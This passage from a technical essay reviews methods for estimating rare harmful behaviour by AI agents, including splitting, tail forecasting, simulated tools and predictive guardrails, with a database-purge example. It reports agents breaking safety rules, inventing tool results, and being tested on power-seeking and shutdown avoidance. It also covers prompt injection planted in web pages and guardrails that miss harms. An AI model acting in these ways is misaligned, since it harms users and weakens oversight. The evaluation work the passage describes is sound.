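Engineers used splitting long before anyone applied it to language models, and its record in control tasks is mixed. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, compared it with ordinary sampling and with their own method, neural bridge sampling, which replaces splitting's sharp levels with a gradual preference for more severe outcomes. Their method uses the slope of the severity score to find changes that make a run worse, and a neural network reshapes the space of starting conditions so the search can move through it more easily.

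Each method had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator calls for the full test. The table gives the typical error over ten trials as a multiple of the failure rate, calculated from the mean-square errors that Sinha and colleagues report.

| Task | Failure rate | Ordinary sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a rocket, first design | 1 in 43,000 | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
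| Landing a rocket, second design | 1 in 4,200 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Driving a small car up a hill | 1 in 62,500 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Racing a car, first agent | about 1 in 40,000 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.48 |
| Racing a car, second agent | about 1 in 105,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Splitting did well on the rockets, where the score was the distance between the landing point and the centre of the pad. It barely helped with the racing cars and did worse than ordinary sampling on the hill. Sinha and colleagues attribute the poor result on the hill to the irregular shape of the failure region, which made it hard for restarted runs to move away from the runs they came from.

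Two of the tasks also show why rare failures need to be measured separately. Other researchers had formally verified that the hill controller would succeed from every permitted starting position, but only for a car that began at rest. The failures in the table appeared when Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed. The two racing agents had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed badly more than twice as often.

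### Splitting with language models

Response length is one of the few language model behaviours with an obvious graded score. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often a prompt makes a model produce at least 20,000 tokens, which can be costly for whoever runs the model. They also studied extreme repetition. Their method, RareTrap, is a form of subset simulation that requires only the model's answers.

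To make each prompt, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second, "surrogate" model. The first round has 1,000 prompts. Each later round keeps the 100 prompts with the most severe answers and tries 900 small changes to the numbers that produced them.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 878 tokens. The next two levels were 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the answers in the fourth round reached 20,000. The estimated probability of an answer reaching 20,000 tokens was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, after 3,700 evaluations. The same number of ordinary samples would have produced about one such answer on average. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was much higher, at 1 in 76 after 1,900 evaluations. Across ten open-weight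 models, estimates for the two behaviours ranged from 1 in 2,400 to certainty and needed between 200 and 3,700 evaluations.

In each of four set-ups, Eshra and colleagues repeated the procedure five times, and the average fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They do not claim the same accuracy for much rarer events, which they could not check. They also note that ties can bias the estimate, because the worst tenth is ambiguous if many answers have the same score. A purge score that only counted failed safeguards would have this problem with adaptive levels.

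Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are "not estimates of deployment prevalence". The prompts come from a mathematical construction, not from users, and their mix depends on the surrogate model. Changing the surrogate moved the estimated rate of extreme repetition in Qwen3.8-27B from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,100. The company could replace these prompts with its own generator of client databases, but the result would still depend on how well the generator matched the operating distribution.

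Splitting can also work on a model's internal activity. Parulekar and Liu use adaptive splitting this way in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the July 2026 paper that found importance sampling returned zero for the rarest tokens. Their score measures how far a chosen token is from being the model's most likely next token. They tested the method on rare tokens from Wu and Hilton's experiments, in models with one, two and four layers.

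Splitting was less biased than the best earlier method based on internal activity, which tended to overestimate the rarest events. But splitting's estimates were more scattered, and some were far too low. When the scoring rule penalised high and low estimates about equally, splitting scored better on two of the three models and about the same on the third. When the rule penalised underestimates much more, the older method scored better because its errors were mostly overestimates, which are safer. A company deciding whether to allow a dangerous plan might well prefer the second rule.

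The method restarts from artificial patterns of internal activity, which it draws from a distribution fitted to real ones. Parulekar and Liu traced several large underestimates to this distribution's poor fit in the tails rather than to resemblance between restarts. Some artificial patterns may also correspond to no possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe the method as "not a formal safety-certification method".

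### When the score is a poor guide

A half-written answer may give little sign of how it will end. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured how much this matters. Weighted Ensemble, a method from molecular simulation, pauses generation partway through a set of answers, sorts the partial answers into groups and sets how many copies to continue from each group. Each answer has a weight, and each group's total weight stays the same.

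Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial answers look harmless and 10 look worrying. The tester could continue 500 copies from each group, giving each harmless-looking copy a weight of 0.99/500 and each worrying one 0.01/500. Adding up the weights of the copies that end as harmful answers gives an estimate of the probability of harm. Because the tester continues copies from every group, this estimate is right on average however the groups are formed, though poor groups make it less precise.

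In one test, Liu and colleagues had a small model continue a children's story. The rare event was a toxic continuation, which had a probability of about 1 in 81,000. They repeated the test 40 times, using 14,336 samples for each estimate.

| How the tester formed the groups | Relative error of one estimate | Efficiency compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.6 | 0.18 |
| By the toxicity score of the text so far | 3.9 | 0.38 |
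| By the model's internal activity at first, then by the toxicity score | 1.6 | 2.16 |

Ordinary sampling with the same budget would have a relative error of about 2.4, so grouping by the toxicity score alone was worse than not grouping. Early in a story the score was nearly uninformative, and the procedure used its copies on the wrong answers. The model's internal activity was more informative early on, but even when it was used, a single estimate was typically off by more than the probability itself. The reference probability is uncertain because it rests on about 13 toxic stories in a million samples. In the same test, the steering method of Angell and colleagues had a relative error of about 3.0.

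Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to three kinds of request, using 1,024 samples for each estimate. The average estimate over five repetitions differed from the reference rate by 14% to 26% when the method used internal activity, and by 32% to 61% when it used only the harmfulness score. These events had probabilities between 1 in 400 and 1 in 26, and ordinary sampling would already be adequate at the upper end.

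Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event six to seven times more common. Weighted Ensemble's estimates from the old samples were within 14% of the new reference rate, while those from two importance-sampling methods were about 60% too low. These methods had concentrated on the original event and rarely sampled the milder cases. If the company later decides to count any loss that takes a week to repair, it could reuse its weighted runs in the same way.

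A tester without a good score can try to learn one. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an input a higher score the closer its internal representation is to those of known failures. On images of handwritten digits, the method's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of subset simulation with a traditional score. The paper also estimates how often a population of users would get harmful answers from a language model when at least one user in 1,000 was trying to. The average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates had intervals of about 28% on either side, so the test cannot confirm that accuracy.

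For the language model, a high learned score did not always mean harm. Wang and colleagues therefore corrected the estimate:

harm rate = (share of runs above the score threshold) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring runs that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful runs that score highly. If 1 run in 1,000 scores highly, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.5, the harm rate is 1 in 2,500. But Wang and colleagues needed labelled failures both to build the score and to measure its precision and recall. After 3,000 clean runs, the company has no losses to label, and a score learned from artificial losses might be low for the kinds of loss its agent would actually cause.

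### Forecasting from the highest scores

Splitting must eventually produce the harm to estimate its rate, and forecasting is meant to avoid this step. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a few hundred or a thousand queries and predicted how dangerous the worst query among tens of thousands would be. They started from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. This probability can be small but positive even if no answer during the test was harmful.

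The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot the logarithm of the share of queries at or above each score. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is that share.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the result back into a probability.

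Suppose the company measures the purge plan's probability of loss on each of 1,000 databases. One database in 100 has a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the worst has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. On this scale, a straight line means that −ln p is multiplied by the same factor, here three quarters, whenever the number of databases grows tenfold.

| Worst database in | −ln p | Probability of loss on that database |
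|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 1 in 49 |

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. In one of these, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of S is a straight line for high scores. The theory does not guarantee that elicitation scores belong to this family. Jones and colleagues argue that they might, by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and then test the idea.

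In their main test, Jones and colleagues used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the elicitation probabilities came from four Claude models. To save computation, the researchers mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from each Claude model's token probabilities. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

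The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must have raised the average considerably. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

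Other behaviours were easier to forecast. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each query and counted those that contained useful harmful information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. When no instructions in the test set made the bad answer more likely than not, the average error was 0.19 orders of magnitude. Probabilities above one half have little room to rise, which may explain part of this accuracy.

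The worst query is not the same as the harm rate, which is an average over all queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers every query once,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The forecasts used the measured probabilities for ordinary queries and the fitted line for extreme ones. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. An error that large is the difference between a tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000 and a rate of 1 in 500.

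### A cause missing from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the test set is large enough to show how the distribution's extreme tail behaves. They note that people may adapt their queries to a model, and that the ten highest scores depend partly on luck. Their longest forecast covered a thousandfold increase in the number of queries.

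The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. Suppose one client database in 5,000 has a peculiarity that makes the purge plan destroy live records every time. A fair sample of 1,000 databases would contain no such database 82% of the time. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary faults, and the company would still forecast a probability of 1 in 180 for the worst of 10,000 databases, even though about two of the 10,000 would be certain to lose live records. The company could not detect this error by checking whether the ten points fall on a straight line, because the faults that produced those points are unrelated to the peculiarity.

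Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found large errors of this kind in practice. They measured the probability that a model's response to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050 others, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but the forecast covered only an eightfold increase in the number of prompts.

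Angell and colleagues got a better result when they used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst risk among the rest. Their test was easier because they split the requests at random, which put different wordings of the same request in both groups.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error by cause. Chance variation among the top scores affects every model. With ten points and the usual way of plotting them, it tends to make the forecast too high. If the true curve bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. A rare kind of input missing from the test makes the forecast too low. Better curve fitting cannot correct this last error if scores on common inputs contain no information about the rare ones.

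They therefore changed the models. During training, they repeatedly divided a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stood in for deployment, and trained the model so that forecasts from the test set would be more accurate for the larger set. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 for a language model instructed never to reveal a password, and by a factor of 14 for an agent avoiding traps in a simple grid. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically cut it by a factor of about three. In each case, the rare inputs were common enough to appear in the larger training set. The company could not use this method to prepare for a type of database it had never collected.

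The purge plan also has a more basic problem. If the company runs the plan once on each of 3,000 databases and sees no loss, every measured probability is zero and the score −ln(−ln p) is minus infinity, so no line can be fitted. Measuring the probabilities directly would take far more runs. A database with a 1 in 10,000 chance of loss produces one loss in 10,000 runs on average, and making that many runs on each of 1,000 databases would take ten million runs. That is more than 300 times the roughly 30,000 clean runs that would support the tolerated rate. To reduce the number of runs, Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning queries that are unlikely to be among the highest-scoring, or using importance sampling.

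The score can be something other than a probability of harm. For the agent in the grid, Schwarzer and Niekum used how far the agent's result fell short of the best possible one, on average. The company could count the active records each purge wrongly selects and forecast the largest count in a year. To turn that forecast into a harm rate, it would still need to know how often a wrong selection leads to an irreversible loss.

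## Checking whether the simulator predicts what actions do

The methods so far estimate how often the purge plan causes harm in simulation. That estimate is useful only if commands have the same effects in the simulator as in the real database. Suppose the real database automatically deletes a customer's invoices along with the customer's record, but the simulator leaves the invoices in place. No simulated purge can lose an invoice, so adding runs to the original 3,000 or using importance sampling or splitting would not reveal the problem.

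A copy of the real database software would delete the invoices too. Errors like this are more likely when a model has to predict what the software would do.

### Language models as substitutes for tools

Using a language model to imitate an agent's tools began with ToolEmu. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of each tool and the agent's input to it, and GPT-4 wrote the tool's response. GPT-4 also generated the starting state, so a tester could try an agent on a smart lock or a traffic control system without building either. In an adversarial version, GPT-4 also received a description of what might go wrong and set up situations in which those failures could happen.

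Human annotators judged whether each simulation could have happened with real tools, and whether the failures that ToolEmu flagged were genuine.

| | Standard version | Adversarial version |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic simulations | 91.9% | 85.6% |
| Flagged failures that were genuine | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Test cases with a genuine failure | 39.6% | 50.0% |

Ruan and colleagues also tried to reproduce seven failures on a real virtual machine and succeeded with six. These results show that most of the failures ToolEmu finds are real. But nobody ran the apparently harmless cases with real tools, so the number of real failures it misses is unknown. A company needs that number if it approves a plan because no harm appeared in the simulation. Ruan and colleagues present ToolEmu as a way to help human testers find failures quickly, not to replace them.

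An invented starting state can also be wrong. If a user asks an agent to stop the five programs using the most processor time, ToolEmu makes up five programs. To avoid this, *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents* (Lin and Milani Fard, 2025) runs the agent's commands on the real computer as long as they only read information. A language model then simulates the remaining commands, starting from what the real ones returned. For the purge, the simulator could start with the client's actual tables and deletion rules.

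In Lin and Milani Fard's experiment on the grader, GPT-3.5 correctly judged 55% of 162 recorded agent runs by itself, and 74% when GPT-4 first described the possible risks. Lin and Milani Fard did not test whether the real starting state improves the simulation, and left this to future work. They also warn that even a read-only command can be unsafe, since it can expose passwords.

### Correct responses from a wrong database

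A simulated tool has to return a plausible response and keep track of what has changed. *EnvSimBench* tests these two abilities separately. It gives a language model the complete state of a small software environment, a tool call, and the code that carries out the call. The model must predict the tool's response and list every change to the state. The correct answers come from running the code. The benchmark has 400 problems from 167 environments, and the table shows how seven models performed.

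| Changes made by the call | Final state correct, all seven models | Final state correct, GPT-5.4 | Response correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | 100% | 71% |
| 1–2 | 22–50% | 40% | 80% |
| 3–6 | 8.5–17.5% | 17.5% | 75% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% | 26% | 74% |

The models nearly always recognised when nothing would change, but usually got the state wrong when something did. They often left out side effects, such as the deleted invoices in the example above. When a call made at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right response 50% to 64% of the time. In those cases, an agent in the simulation would have no sign of the error.

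When a call made five or more changes, many models predicted none. In a purge check this would be the worst possible error, because the grader would find every live record still there and label the run harmless.

These scores probably exaggerate the problem. The models answered without extended reasoning, and a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the correct state in any detail. A wrong timestamp would rarely matter for a purge. The models also did better on large updates that repeat one simple change many times, and a bulk deletion might be like that. On the other hand, every problem started from a correct state, whereas in a simulation of a whole plan, each error would carry over into the next step.

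A tester can also compare a simulator with a live service. *MCP-Persona* (2026) did this for code that imitates 14 tools from the office platform Lark, using 25 successful and 25 failed interactions with the real tools. The researchers worked out the state before each interaction and loaded it into the simulator, so that any difference in the result came from the simulator's logic. The simulated tools reproduced Lark's specific error codes, while a baseline simulator returned generic error messages. But with only 50 interactions, the 95% upper bound on the share of mismatches would be 5.8% even if all of them had matched.

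### Predicting harm instead of the next state

A safety check may not need every detail of the next state. SafePred, which checks each action of a computer-using agent, asks a language model to predict only the consequences that matter to safety. The model receives the proposed action, the task, a text version of the screen, the agent's current plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. Another language model has extracted these policies from safety documents and merged duplicates. Chen and colleagues add one general policy that actions must serve the user's task.

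The model predicts the immediate change on the screen. It also predicts whether the action will help or hinder the task in the long term and whether it could cause something irreversible. It compares both the short-term and long-term predictions with the policies. When SafePred blocks an action, it suggests an alternative, and the agent revises its plan before proposing another action. Each new proposal is another chance for a harmful action to get past the predictor, and a later section examines this effect.

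In one case, an agent was about to type a placeholder password into a command that needed administrator rights. The model predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts. After the warning, the agent stopped and waited for the user to enter the password.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on two benchmarks. OS-Harm has desktop tasks in which the agent may misbehave or encounter malicious instructions, and WASP has web tasks with malicious instructions planted in the pages.

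| | Tasks without a policy violation, no guardrail | With SafePred | Tasks completed, no guardrail | With SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 87.0% | 99.0% | 22.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP | 54.8% | 97.6% | 63.1% | 97.6% |

This is a large improvement in safety, and the agent also completed more tasks. The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harms, which is its main purpose, is weaker. On the 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, the agent complied with the policies 93.2% of the time without a guardrail and 100% of the time with SafePred, a difference of three tasks. Removing the long-term prediction lowered compliance to about 93%, again a difference of three tasks.

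SafePred also depends on the information the model receives. In the purge example, the text on the screen might include the delete command but not the blank "last active" dates that make it dangerous. Chen and colleagues add that vague policies lead to wrong risk assessments even when the model predicts the future state correctly.

### How 99% accuracy can hide most of the harm

Developers often report a predictor's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right. Like a grader's rate of agreement with people, accuracy mainly measures performance on harmless cases. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful.

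| Predictor | Harmful actions caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 99% | 0% |
| Warns rarely | 20 | 20 | 99% | 20% |
| Warns often | 90 | 190 | 98% | 90% |

The second predictor is 99% accurate but catches only 20 of the 100 harmful actions. The third catches 90 but has the lowest accuracy, so if the company chose by accuracy, it would reject the only useful predictor.

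The same applies to predictions of state. If 99% of an agent's commands only read data, a simulator that is right about every read and 23% of the writes is 99.2% accurate. The best of the seven models in *EnvSimBench* scored 23% on calls that changed something.

Chen and colleagues had SafePred label each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. It labeled 90.6% of the steps correctly and raised false alarms on 4.5% of the safe ones. They do not report recall, the share of unsafe steps that SafePred caught, and it cannot be calculated from these two figures without knowing what share of the steps were unsafe. Recall would be about 47% if one step in ten was unsafe, and about 71% if one in five was.

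As with a grader, low recall in a predictor weakens the evidence from runs without a warning. If a predictor gave a warning in only 20% of harmful runs, 3,000 runs without a warning would support a harm rate of at most 5 in 1,000.

### Estimating risk from recorded runs

Pro2Guard estimates risk by counting instead of asking a language model. The developer chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. Each combination of answers is a state, so every recorded run becomes a sequence of states. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues model these sequences as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

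P(i → j) = (observed moves from i to j) / (all observed moves from i).

Let h(i) be the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state i. It is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safely finished run. For every other state, it is the average over the possible next states:

h(i) = P(i → 1) × h(1) + P(i → 2) × h(2) + … + P(i → K) × h(K).

Solving these equations for all K states gives the risks of 0.04 and 0.34 in the earlier robot example.

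The first formula causes the difficulty with rare harms. Suppose the company has records of 3,000 purges. In 30 of them, the copy to the archive failed and the plan stopped safely. The only other possible outcome after a failed copy is that the plan deletes the record anyway, causing a loss. This outcome never appears in the records, so its estimated probability is 0/30, and the plan's harm rate calculated from the chain is exactly zero.

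Thirty safe outcomes do not rule out a 9.5% chance of a loss after a failed copy. Since 1% of runs have a failed copy, the harm rate could be about 1 in 1,050. This is almost the same as the bound of 1 in 1,000 from the clean runs, so multiplying the two rates adds almost no information and hides the uncertainty.

To avoid such zeros, Pro2Guard uses Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant α to the count of every possible move. With α = 1, the probability of a loss after a failed copy becomes 1/32, and the plan's harm rate is about 1 in 3,100. With α = 0.1, the harm rate is about 1 in 30,000. Both estimates use the same records, but the first is three times the company's tolerated rate and the second is a third of it. When a move has never occurred, its estimated probability depends mostly on α.

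Smoothing also adds no probability to any move that the developer has declared impossible. If the company assumed that a purge could never affect the backups, the chain would give a loss like the one at PocketOS a probability of zero regardless of α.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give a formula for how many moves must be observed to estimate the risk. In their example with ten states, observing about 1,087 moves out of each state puts the estimate within 0.05 of the true risk with 99% confidence. That margin is adequate for a robot with a 34% risk, but it is 500 times the rate the company tolerates.

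In tests on hazardous household tasks, Pro2Guard worked mainly by stopping the agent. When it halted every run with an estimated risk above 0.1, unsafe runs fell from 40.6% to 2.6%, but completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 10.4%. When it instead prompted the agent to reconsider, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and 47.7% of tasks were completed.

With a risk limit of 0.3, Pro2Guard also gave advance warning in all seven driving scenarios. But in one scenario, the three ordinary driving states that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues list had estimated collision risks of 42%, 47% and 57%. Any of these would have triggered a warning, so the result is weak evidence that the method can tell dangerous moments from safe ones.

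### Whether predictions make agents safer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined this approach more closely on two sets of tasks. HarnessAudit has office work with rules about tools and confidential information, and IS-Bench has household tasks in a simulated home. They tested four models as agents, each without predictions, with a predictor that the agent could choose to consult, and with a compulsory check like SafePred's that could block actions.

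The HarnessAudit figures below are scores out of 100. The last two columns give the percentage of household tasks that the agent completed with its safety confirmed.

| Agent | Office safety, no prediction | Optional | Compulsory | Office tasks, no prediction | Compulsory | Household safe success, no prediction | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
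| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The compulsory check made all four agents safer at office work, by 3 to 10 points, but helped only Gemini in the household tasks. Compared with working without predictions, it used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks and three times as many in the household tasks. Optional predictions made two of the four agents less safe at office work.

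To find out why, Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs. They gave each model the run up to some point and the next proposed action, and had it predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The test went up to the sixth action in HarnessAudit and the third in IS-Bench.

Many predictors had high accuracy but low recall, for the reason shown in the earlier table. Several also caught fewer violations after the first action, even when their accuracy hardly changed. On office tasks, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall at every later action than at the first. By the sixth action, predicting each step in turn gave this model higher accuracy but lower recall than predicting the sixth directly. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly steady recall when it predicted later actions directly.

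The task was hard partly because the predictor had to predict both the agent's next action and that action's result. In a simulated check that runs the whole plan, the agent chooses its own actions, so only errors in predicting their results remain.

### Inverted predictions and real executions

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions in the compulsory check. In one condition they inverted the predictions, so that the check blocked actions the predictor had rated safe and allowed those it had rated risky. In another they replaced the prediction with a real test, which ran the action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the result. Each table cell gives the office safety score, then the task score.

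| Feedback to the agent | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Result of a real test | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The inverted predictions gave the highest safety scores, probably because most actions are harmless. An inverted check blocks most of these actions, so the agent does too little to break many rules. A safety score is therefore weak evidence of prediction quality unless the tester also looks at how much work the agent completed.

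In a milder test, Zhao and colleagues kept the predictor's verdict but replaced its explanation with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its task score fell by 10.5, while both of Gemini's scores fell. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents do not reliably use the content of predictions. But the verdict still identified which actions to block, so Qwen's result mainly shows that blocking can work without a useful explanation.

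Gemini achieved its best combination of safety and completed work with real tests, but all three agents still committed violations. Each test covered only one action and the available safety checks, and an agent could still go wrong later. For the purge, this is a reason to run the whole plan in a copy of the database rather than approve its commands one at a time.

In one household run, a correct warning did not prevent an unsafe action. The agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked the action and returned advice to switch the strip off, but this strip could not be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor predicted the same hazard but gave it a risk of 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

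### Agents that misuse a correct simulation

Even a perfect simulator may not help if the agent has to decide when to use it and how to interpret the result. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake on a grid, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles.

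Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulation in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made the results even worse. Some agents kept planning without making progress, and others misread the outcome or tested only their first idea. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents simulate several alternatives and compare them.

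These tests measured success instead of safety, and the models are now more than a year old. The office agents that Zhao and colleagues tested were newer but had similar problems when using the predictor was optional. They used it in only 25% to 47% of runs, and some treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to go ahead. One agent filed a compliance report after such a forecast, and the benchmark recorded a rule violation in that run. A company can avoid depending on the agent's judgement by running the simulation itself and automatically blocking the plan if the simulation shows a loss.

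### Testing the simulator before the plan

A simulator can be good enough for completing a task and still omit facts that matter for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that a model trained to predict task success may discard facts that do not affect that success. For example, the date of the last good backup does not affect whether a purge finishes, but it can determine whether a mistaken deletion is permanent.

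Wang and colleagues also say that a model used to evaluate an agent should be sufficiently independent of the agent and cover the conditions it will meet. Zhao and colleagues used the same model as both agent and predictor in their main experiments. If a model wrongly treats a blank date as a sign of an old record, it may propose deleting the record and then predict that the deletion is harmless.

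For the purge, the company can run a real copy of the database and use a model only for services it cannot copy, such as an outside archive. It can then restore the starting states of past purges, repeat the same commands and compare the final records with those the real purges left. It should report the results separately for commands that change data, because the many harmless reads would otherwise hide errors in those commands.

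Past purges may include no losses, so the company also needs to cause some deliberately. It could set up a disposable copy of the whole system, including a test account with the archive service, run commands there that destroy records, and check whether the simulator predicts each loss. If the simulator predicted all of 59 independently chosen losses, the company could claim with 95% confidence that its recall for losses of that kind is at least 95%. The test would give no information about recall for kinds of loss the company did not think to cause.

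## Checking whether behaviour in simulation carries over to real use

Even if a simulator predicts the effect of every command correctly, it can give the wrong harm rate, because real use may involve different databases and requests, and the agent may act differently when it runs for real. To check whether the simulated rate is accurate, a developer has to compare how often a behaviour occurs in simulation with how often it later occurs in real use. OpenAI has done this for several of its chat models.

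### Forecasts for chat models

Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's replay method to forecast how three models in the GPT-5 series would behave after release. They picked user messages at random from logged ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message (the "prefix"), and had the new model answer.

Language-model graders then checked each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool call. After each release, the same graders labelled real conversations. A grader that misses half the cases of some behaviour therefore halves both the forecast and the measured rate, so the two can still be compared.

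The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business customers, programmers' direct use of the models, and any conversation with an attached file, so the results apply to ordinary chats.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not have influenced the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

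### How close the forecasts came

Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 and that some errors were roughly ten times larger.

A correlation like this mostly shows that the simulation separates common behaviours from rare ones. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, so forecasts can be wrong by a factor of three and still correlate well with them. Dividing every forecast by ten would not have changed the correlation.

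Developers also want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. These prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the real rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). If the 13 cases were independent, the 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy would run from 64% to 99.8%. For changes of this size across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation's accuracy was 84%.

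Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. A developer who relied on those results would have missed an almost sixfold increase in the real rate with GPT-5.4.

### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The results did not support their prediction.

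They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If K of N real responses showed the behaviour and the forecast rate was p, the score was

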